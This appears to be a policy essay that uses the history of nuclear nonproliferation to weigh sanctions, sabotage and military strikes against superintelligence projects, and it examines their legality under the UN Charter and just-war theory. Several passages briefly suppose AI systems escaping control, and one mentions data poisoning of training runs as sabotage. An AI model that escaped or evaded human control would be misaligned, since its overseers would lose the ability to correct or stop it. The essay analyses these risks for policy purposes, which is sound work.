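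A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5 per cent of that isotope, and a weapon uses about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it. Civilian nuclear industries use much of the same equipment, so a government can come close to a bomb while denying that it wants one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that declared material stays in civilian use.

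### Allies under pressure

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking a nuclear bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from his country. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and loans for South Korean power reactors, and in early 1976 Park cancelled it. That same year, Taiwan promised to stop its reprocessing work, but it later resumed the work in secret. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

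Historians mostly credit American pressure for both decisions. According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies these cases, the two governments held back even after starting their programmes because they didn't want to damage their ties with the United States. Each relied on American help against a dangerous neighbour, and each could comply without giving up nuclear power. Even so, it took the United States more than ten years to stop Taiwan's programme for good.

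A patron has less leverage over a dependent state's nuclear programme when it wants something else from that state more. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored the aid because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. By the time it cut aid again in 1990, Pakistan could already build a bomb. A superpower that wanted an ally's chips, bases or investment might be just as reluctant to punish it over AI research.

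### Osirak and al-Kibar

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel.

Evidence that emerged after 2003 makes the attack look much less successful than it had before. Iraq's nuclear programme had been drifting, with little political drive to make a weapon, according to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on the new research in The National Interest. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to take a harder, slower technical route and wasted a great deal of effort, but ten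 years later it was on the verge of having a bomb.

Defenders of the attack can point to that slower route, and to the possibility that Saddam Hussein would eventually have sought a bomb anyway, though we can't know whether he would have. But the attack also left outsiders knowing less about Iraq's programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that when American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, they missed some because the United States didn't know where they were, or even that they existed. Inspectors found much of the programme only after Iraq had lost that war.

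Israel's other surprise attack turned out better. In 2007 it bombed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains to hide what they were. Few leaders condemned Israel, and no sign has emerged that Syria tried again.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, that the target's stage of development may explain such differences. In her view, a state with little nuclear equipment may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Iraq fits this pattern poorly, since it was at an early stage in 1981 and responded by trying harder. Syria may have given up partly because it relied on foreign builders and soon had a civil war to fight.

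### Iraq and Libya gave up their programmes

Outside pressure led Iraq to dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed in place. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely because they wrongly believed that the programmes were still active. IAEA inspectors had been back in Iraq for months and had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the invading governments didn't believe the evidence.

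The same mistake would be easier to make with AI. Nuclear inspectors could look for uranium and centrifuges, but a government accused of seeking superintelligence would have to show that none of its data centres was running software to develop it.

Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Supporters of force credit the invasion, and others credit years of sanctions and secret talks in which Libya had already shown interest in a deal. The timing fits both explanations. Libya also gave up relatively little, because many of the centrifuge parts it had bought were still in their crates.

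In return, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, received relief from sanctions and informal assurances about his security. Eight years later the United States backed a NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him. NATO intervened because he was attacking his own people, not to exploit his disarmament, but North Korean officials have cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep their weapons. Governments have little reason to limit their nuclear programmes if they expect punishment either way. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries even after they accepted such limits.

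### North Korea's eight-year freeze

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after IAEA inspectors found irregularities in its nuclear accounts. The Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". Fuhrmann explains that they held back partly because of the harm that war might have done. In 1994 the two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil, two civilian reactors and an easing of sanctions.

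The freeze lasted eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium. Washington then abandoned the agreement while it was preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Since then the UN has imposed increasingly severe sanctions, and China and Russia voted for many of them, but North Korea has kept building weapons.

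North Korea cheated on the agreement, as critics say, but the agreement also stopped the plutonium programme for longer than any air strike has stopped a comparable one, as its defenders point out. A similar agreement on AI could close the declared data centres for years and still fail because of a hidden project.

### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2015 deal

Iran has faced nearly every kind of pressure. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged some of its centrifuges, but Iran went on to install thousands more. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, adding to American and UN sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, give up most of its stockpile and admit more inspectors. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

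Sanctions helped bring this about, but so did a US concession. The United States had earlier insisted that Iran stop all uranium enrichment, and it reached a deal only after it accepted some enrichment under inspection.

President Trump left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed Iran was still complying. Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated this was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency also said it had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

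### The strikes on Iran and their aftermath

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 while the United States and Iran were still negotiating, and the United States then bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the damage devastating and thought it had delayed Iran considerably, but warned that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild.

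By February 2026 Iran and the United States were negotiating again. Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. The United States wanted Iran to end all enrichment and to limit its missiles and its support for armed groups. After a meeting in Geneva on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported significant progress and said technical talks would follow the next week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers.

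The heaviest fighting died down in April. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says a June memorandum ended the war, but a November Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, treats the war as unfinished, as do Iranian officials. After talks in June, Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry promised only to follow its existing obligations and its own laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

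Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for the first time in 20 years. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States didn't need a deal. Three days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the bombed sites would stay closed until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met.

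The strikes destroyed a great deal. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Sceptics of air strikes might have expected a shorter interruption.

But the IAEA no longer knows where the 440.9 kilograms are, or where Iran keeps another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Before June 2025 its inspectors worked in Iranian facilities almost every day. Now the agency has to rely on what it can observe from outside. It has noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where it thinks Iran keeps the uranium. It has also asked about an enrichment plant in the same complex, which inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. Nobody outside Iran can say whether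 the country is closer to a bomb than it was in 2025 or further from one.

Iran also learned from the wars that negotiating offers little protection, since both attacks came during talks. The wars hurt the attackers too. Vance blamed the war, which raised consumer prices, for Republican losses in the November midterm elections, though Trump said he would do it again.

### How often do sanctions succeed?

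Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so researchers have tried to count them. The best-known attempt, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers sanctions of every kind from the First World War to 2000, including attempts to free political prisoners and to overthrow governments. It classes about a third of its 204 observations as successful. This standard was fairly generous, because sanctions counted as successful if they made at least a modest contribution to a goal that the sanctioning country partly achieved.

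Sanctions have worked better when they demanded less, and stopping a superintelligence project would be a large demand. In Hufbauer's later figures, published by the online magazine Cato Unbound, sanctions aimed at modest policy changes succeeded 23 times and failed 23 times between 1914 and 2014. Sanctions meant to change a government or weaken an army have a worse record, according to EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy research.

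*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes, and accepted only five. Pape attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. That cut the success rate from about 35 per cent to 4. He thinks sanctions rarely work because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policies, and because governments find substitutes for the missing goods or shift the hardship onto their opponents.

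Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed this in an exchange with Pape that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The success rate depends heavily on how one counts countries that gave way under sanctions and force together. Pape was right to remove these cases, because he wanted to know what sanctions achieve alone. But his figure of 5 out of 115 doesn't measure how well the combination works, which matters to a government that intends to escalate from sanctions to force. Elliott also warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that general conclusions are difficult because the cases vary so much and the models explain so little of the variation.

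Both counts may also miss the most successful threats. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made that threat credible. Over the same period, sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way.

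Suppose ten countries are considering a bomb. Seven depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea before anyone imposes sanctions. The other three go ahead and continue despite sanctions. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds three failures out of three, although the sanctions policy stopped seven of the ten countries. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since. American policy doesn't explain all of this decline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in the same period and some countries had less need of a bomb.

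If Miller is right, threats would be most useful against countries that haven't yet started a frontier AI project and need American chips and protection. They would be least useful against the United States and China, whose companies started years ago.

### When do states attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use the bomb or become more aggressive. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation generally did not deter them. This supports the forecast behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that a sufficiently frightened state will sabotage its rival.

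The study's finding is weaker support than it looks, because the targets didn't yet have nuclear weapons. Some governments also did worry about the consequences of attacking. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called off the attack, partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb al-Kibar because he expected a severe backlash, though he thought the mission would be easy.

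The peacetime attacks between 1942 and 2007 caused only modest delays to the programmes they targeted. Wartime raids were less effective because the bombs often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to building a nuclear weapon, when the attacker had the least evidence that it needed to act.

### What the successes had in common

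| Case | Did the target depend on the coercer? | Stage | Demand | Did the coercer keep its side? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | Yes, for defence | Early | No reprocessing plant | Yes | Cancelled the plant |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | Yes, for defence | Early | No reprocessing | Mostly | Stopped, resumed secretly, stopped again |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Early | None before the attack | No promise made | Began a larger secret programme |
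| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | Advanced, then dismantled | Disarmament, later a new government | No | Disarmed; the United States invaded |
| Libya, 2003 | No, but sanctions hurt it | Early | Give up weapons programmes | For eight years | Complied |
| North Korea, 1994 | No | Close to a bomb | Freeze plutonium | Late and in part | Froze it for eight years, then built bombs |
| Iran, 2015 | No | Advanced | Limit enrichment | Until 2018 | Complied, then exceeded the limits |
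| Iran, 2025–26 | No | Advanced | End enrichment; other limits added in 2026 | No deal reached | Lost facilities; shut out inspectors |

A state's dependence on the country pressuring it made the clearest difference to whether it gave in, but dependence is also the hardest condition to create. Allies generally concede more readily than rivals, because rivals expect further conflicts and don't want to look weak in them (CNAS, 2019). China would be in the position of a rival if the United States demanded that it stop AI research.

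Acting early helped, though Osirak shows that it isn't enough. AI is at an early stage in the sense that nobody has built superintelligence, but the leading companies already have the researchers, the chips and models that help with AI research. In that respect, their position looks more like Iran's in 2015 than Libya's in 2003.

Limited demands worked better than broad ones with both Iran and North Korea. ControlAI's proposal to ban only superintelligence is closer to the 2015 Iran deal. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of a size that dozens of developers had already exceeded, which makes it closer to asking Iran to stop all enrichment. However, compliance with the narrower ban is harder to check.

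A promise to stop the pressure has to hold after a change of government, and American promises to Iran did not. Miller recommends involving Congress in such deals from the start and delivering the benefits quickly. MIRI's draft includes a promise to end an attack once the target complies, but Chinese leaders would judge an American promise partly by what happened to Iran, Iraq and Libya.

Broad participation is the least certain of these conditions. Iran made its deal when Europe, Russia and China were all taking part, and abandoned the limits after the United States reimposed sanctions on its own. But the United States had also broken its promise and increased its demands, so the number of countries involved may not explain the change. North Korea kept its weapons under sanctions that every UN member was supposed to enforce.

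### AI projects as targets

A large data centre is at least as easy to find as an enrichment plant, but an AI model's progress is harder to measure. The IAEA could measure Iran's most highly enriched uranium to the nearest hundred grams, and knew how much more enrichment it needed for a weapon. No inspector can tell how far an AI model is from superintelligence, so a government could know the location of every large data centre in China and still not know when it had to act.

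AI is also much easier to copy than enriched uranium, which Iran would need years to replace. A model made of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Bombing the data centre that trained it wouldn't destroy copies stored elsewhere. The attack would still hinder large-scale AI research, which takes thousands of chips, but the target could resume wherever it had enough of them. Algorithms are even easier to preserve, since researchers can remember them.

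Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, whereas Iran had several. The American AI industry has far more large sites than Iran did. TSMC's group of factories in Taiwan comes closest to being a single vital facility, but destroying it would not stop existing chips from running.

Commercial value makes an AI project harder to give up. South Korea could cancel a reprocessing plant and keep its nuclear power stations, but an AI company uses the same researchers and data centres, and often the same models, for its products and its most dangerous research. A government that stopped the research would also lose income, jobs and military uses, so a state pressing it to stop would have to threaten more or offer more in return.

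States ran nearly all the nuclear weapons programmes, so a country's leader could order its programme to stop. AI companies are privately owned, and can lobby against a ban, move staff abroad or ask their governments for protection. But they have to obey the state they operate in, as Anthropic did when the United States ordered it to cut off foreign users. This helps a government stop its own companies, but does little to help it stop foreign companies whose government wants them to continue.

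AI may also develop too quickly for sanctions to work. Iraq took ten years after the strike on Osirak to come close to building a bomb, and the dispute over Iran's enrichment has lasted more than 20. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but only after one or two years. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, sanctions that slow might not work until after AI had begun to improve itself. If superintelligence is decades away, the nuclear timetable is a better guide.

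The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and none of the successful cases involved a nuclear-armed target. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but American officials decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, and also held back. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site during the Gulf War, when Israel already had the bomb, but none came close to it. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging for a coalition led by the United States and China than for anyone who hopes to stop either of them by force, because the coalition could threaten countries that depend on its leaders before those countries start a programme.

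## When would force against an AI project be lawful or just?

The history of nuclear programs gives some idea of what an attack on an AI project might achieve, but it doesn't settle whether a government would have the right to launch one. Legality matters even to a leader who would break the law to prevent extinction, because allies who think an attack is illegal may refuse to lend bases or join sanctions, and rivals can later use the same justification for their own attacks.

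### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. Yudkowsky wants leaders to threaten bluntly so that nobody misunderstands them, but a blunt threat is also easier to recognise as a breach of the Charter.

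The UN Charter makes two exceptions to its ban on force. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Under Chapter VII the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to international peace.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whose analysis Middle East Eye summarised, describes three positions on how early a state may act in self-defence. Some lawyers say it must wait until an attack has occurred. Others allow pre-emptive force against an attack that is about to happen. A few also allow preventive force against a danger that may arise later, but Milanovic says most international lawyers find that view untenable.

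The classic test for pre-emptive force comes from a dispute over the steamer *Caroline*. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the ship because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

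The Security Council could decide that a superintelligence project threatens the peace, even if no attack is imminent, and then order sanctions or authorise an attack on the project. That takes nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A state must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each block action against their own projects and those of their friends. In practice, the Council could authorise force only against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend action.

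### Could AI research count as an imminent attack?

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and said it was acting in self-defence. Twelve days later the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0, with the United States in favour, to condemn the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. *Resolution 487* (1981) noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the IAEA said its safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. It also recognised every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and called the attack a serious threat to the inspection system.

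A government whose data centre was attacked could claim the same right, since data centres are mostly used for peaceful work. But it could not cite a clean inspection, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. A country that expects accusations therefore has some reason to want inspectors.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried to loosen the test. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a section of the White House's 2002 security strategy, argued that governments must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, and so strengthens the case for acting despite uncertainty about when and where the enemy will attack (quoted in Brookings, 2002). Supporters of force against AI projects reason in much the same way. Brookings (2002) pointed out that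 the administration was stretching pre-emption to cover preventive war. Within months, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan then asked 16 prominent figures to review the rules. Their report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), accepted self-defence against an imminent attack. But the panel refused to widen Article 51 any further and wanted states to go to the Security Council about urgent but less immediate threats, as RFE/RL reported. It reasoned that if one state could start a preventive war on its own judgement, every state could.

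Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 reopened the argument. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, set out a more flexible test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under his test, a state may strike first if its adversary is committed to attacking and able to attack, and the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. He would count an adversary as able to attack if it is about to acquire the capability, particularly if it could then hide its weapons underground. He also thinks a state deserves more leeway when its existence is at stake. But he found reasonable arguments on both sides about whether Israel had met the test, because negotiations with Iran were continuing.

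Terry Gill, a professor of military law, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that Israel's strikes on Iran looked like preventive war, because he saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack. Just Security's *Indefensible* added that Iran had no nuclear weapons, while Israel had dozens and would have retaliated. But an article in the journal *JUSTICE* called the strikes fully lawful, and the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* also sided with Israel, because it considered an Iranian attack imminent. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany noted in Just Security that several Western governments, including France and Germany, had reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. Gill doesn't think such sympathy changes the law. Lawyers widely treat the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule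 so basic that almost every state would have to agree to a new exception.

Schmitt's test is much more permissive than Webster's, so it is a fair way to test the argument for using force against an AI project. The result depends on which danger the attacker fears.

| Schmitt's test | A rival might use superintelligence to dominate others | A developer might lose control of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
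| Would there be an armed attack? | Perhaps, after the project succeeds | No state would be attacking anyone |
| Is the adversary committed to it? | Hard to prove | No |
| Can it attack? | Not yet | Not yet |
| Is this the last chance to act? | Possibly | Possibly |

The campaign for a ban is based on the fear of losing control of superintelligence. That fear is the harder one to fit within the law of self-defense, because the developer doesn't want to hurt anyone and its own government would be among the victims. The fear of domination fits better, but building a powerful system doesn't mean a government has decided to attack with it. The proposed middle-power treaty would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. Its members could accept that definition for themselves, but they couldn't impose it on the United States or China.

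Under present law, bombing an AI project without the Council's permission would almost certainly be illegal unless there was good evidence that a government was about to use the system in an attack. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) criticises the law of war for concentrating on how wars start and are fought while neglecting the technology that states develop beforehand. He has a point, but the natural remedy is a law regulating development, because a wider right to attack developers would leave the development itself legal.

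### Hacking and bombing

A state that sabotages an AI project by hacking may not need to claim self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that most hacking does not amount to a use of force. Its main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Stuxnet is a harder case because it broke machinery. Many lawyers think it was a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

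Whether a hack counts as force depends more on its consequences than on its method. Corrupting a training run probably would not count, but setting fire to a substation and cutting power to a hospital probably would. A hack that falls short of force can still be illegal if it violates the target country's sovereignty or the rule against coercive interference in its affairs, though states disagree about how far either rule restricts hacking.

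Physical attacks also have to obey the law of armed conflict, which protects civilian property whoever started the fighting. An army may attack a data centre only if the site makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

Oddly, the law may protect the data centre of a company training an uncontrollable model for the commercial market, even if the model could kill everyone, because the company contributes nothing to any army. A much less dangerous site used to choose an army's bombing targets would have no such protection. Many sites do both commercial and military work. Before striking one, an attacker must compare the military advantage with the harm to civilians who rely on it.

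That harm can be considerable. On 1 March 2026 drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran claimed responsibility. The next morning people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis or check their bank balances, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* notes that such sites also support healthcare, and that replacing a damaged transformer or cooling system can take months. Attacks on data centres are no longer rare. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks on them.

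Governments can reduce the danger to civilians before a war starts. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much risk civilians face. Keeping frontier training away from the computers that run banks and hospitals would help most.

Article XII of the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website requires attackers to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is weaker than the existing rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, however important the mission. Governments considering the draft should ask for the existing rule instead.

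### Economic pressure has more room

International law has no general ban on economic pressure. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that cutting off aid and trade was not illegal intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. But the court also found that the American embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. A government planning sanctions therefore mainly has to check its treaty commitments. If it never promised to sell chips to a country or admit that country's officials, it can refuse without giving a reason.

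Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban most exports to one another. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take certain actions "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. The exception covers, among other things, trade in goods that supply armed forces and action taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The article also permits measures to carry out a member's duties under the UN Charter.

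The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself when the national security exception to WTO trade rules applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that judges may check whether an emergency exists, but gave governments wide discretion over their response. A ban on chips for military use fits the exception fairly easily, but a ban meant only to stop a civilian company from losing control of its AI would have to rely on the emergency clause, which is a less certain argument. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. A losing government can stall such a case by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to work since 2019.

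Another article, XX, permits measures necessary to protect human life, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. A government could make a good case under it if it had outlawed superintelligence at home, but if it exempted its own companies, it would find it hard to explain why only foreign superintelligence threatened human life.

States can also use countermeasures, which break an obligation to a country that has acted illegally in order to make it stop. Freezing a central bank's assets might qualify. Countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of force. But the target must first have broken a rule, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. A lawyer could invoke a state's duty not to let its territory be used to cause serious harm abroad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law,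 combined with the precautionary principle, obliges states to cooperate against dangerous AI and would help justify restrictions that others challenge, but no court has tested this.

### Would an attack be just?

An illegal act can still be just, so a leader also has to consider the ethics. Just-war theorists judge an attack by whether it has a just cause, is a last resort, does good in proportion to its harm, and has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a company is about to train a model that many foreign experts believe could escape control. About 300 people work at its data centre, some neighbouring servers hold hospital records, and nobody there wants to hurt anyone.

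In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state can have just cause to attack before the other side fires, and he defends Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. But he requires a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an obvious intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. The company is preparing, and waiting may be dangerous, but the company has no intent to injure. A supporter of the attack could reply that intent matters only as evidence that harm is likely, and that technical evidence might show the same thing. But intent also matters because it makes the people under attack wrongdoers, rather than people who may have made a mistake.

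David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission for preventive war would cause many more wars, including some based on bad intelligence, because many pairs of rivals have some reason to fear each other's future strength. He accepts a narrow exception for a state threatened by a militaristic regime that has a record of violence and is building weapons of mass destruction. He counts a danger as imminent if it is highly probable, even if it isn't close in time. This supports using force against an AI project only if the danger is highly probable, and published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary enormously. A software company in a democracy also bears little resemblance to the violent regime Luban describes.

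Jeff McMahan's account of who may be attacked is the most favourable to supporters of force. In *Killing in War* (2009) he argues that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they mean no harm. One of his examples is a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes kill, so the pedestrian may use force against him if nothing else will save her.

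AI researchers who have heard the warnings and carry on have less of an excuse than the driver. But his car is about to hit someone, whereas their training run may be harmless. The site's cleaners and electricians have less responsibility than the researchers, and the hospital's patients have none. McMahan has raised this problem about preventive war in general, because it tends to kill people who haven't yet done anything to make themselves liable to attack. An attacker could answer part of the objection by giving a warning and destroying the chips while the building was empty, though the warning would also give the company time to copy its model.

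An attacker who judges proportionality only by counting expected deaths can get either answer by choosing the inputs. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, far more than the 300 at the data centre, so almost any attack would seem proportionate. But if the attack also carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill a million people on average. It would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

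The other two conditions, last resort and chance of success, are more useful because evidence can help show whether they are met. An attack is a last resort only if the attacker has tried inspections, sanctions and negotiation, or has good reason to think they would fail or take too long. Its chance of success depends on what counts as success. Past attacks on nuclear sites mostly just delayed the programs, so the attacker should be able to explain what it would do with a delay of a year or two. An attacker that would use the time to build its own superintelligence no longer has a just cause either.

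### The case for an exception

The best case for relaxing these rules rests on three features of superintelligence. A failure would harm everyone, including the citizens of the country attacked to prevent it, and nobody would get a second chance. Force might also stop working long before anything resembling an attack occurred, since a system that had escaped might be impossible to stop. Lawyers allow pre-emptive force because a state shouldn't have to wait until it can no longer defend itself. If that is the rule's real purpose, it seems arbitrary to require that the threat come from a hostile army.

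States have sometimes accepted force against a danger that nobody intended. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later cited this as an example of necessity, which can excuse an illegal act if it was the only way to prevent a grave and imminent peril. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck outside any country's territory. Under the Commission's rules, necessity cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, so it would not excuse an act of aggression against a country's data centres.

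Walzer also allows a "supreme emergency", such as the prospect of a Nazi victory in 1940, to override even the protection of civilians. He requires the danger to be both catastrophic and imminent. Superintelligence could be catastrophic, but showing that the danger is imminent would require evidence about a particular project, which a general forecast can't provide.

### Who else could use it?

The best argument against an exception is that any state could claim it. If fear of a future catastrophe justifies an attack, China and the United States could each sincerely claim the right to bomb the other's data centres. A low-lying island state could bomb power stations because rising seas will eventually submerge it. Governments could also describe an ordinary rival as a threat to humanity, and the evidence would usually be secret.

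Such an exception would be hard to limit even if governments acted in good faith. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American policymakers rehearse a scenario to work out when and how they might try to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). That recommendation doesn't mention military strikes, though an AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) claims that the report suggested them. Stopping China from building AGI first is a much broader purpose than preventing extinction, yet a government could use the same legal exception for both.

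Supporters can answer that their exception is narrow, because few dangers threaten everyone and leave no second chance. The exception would not cover the island's power stations, but it might cover American and Chinese data centres, where an attack would be most likely to start a world war.

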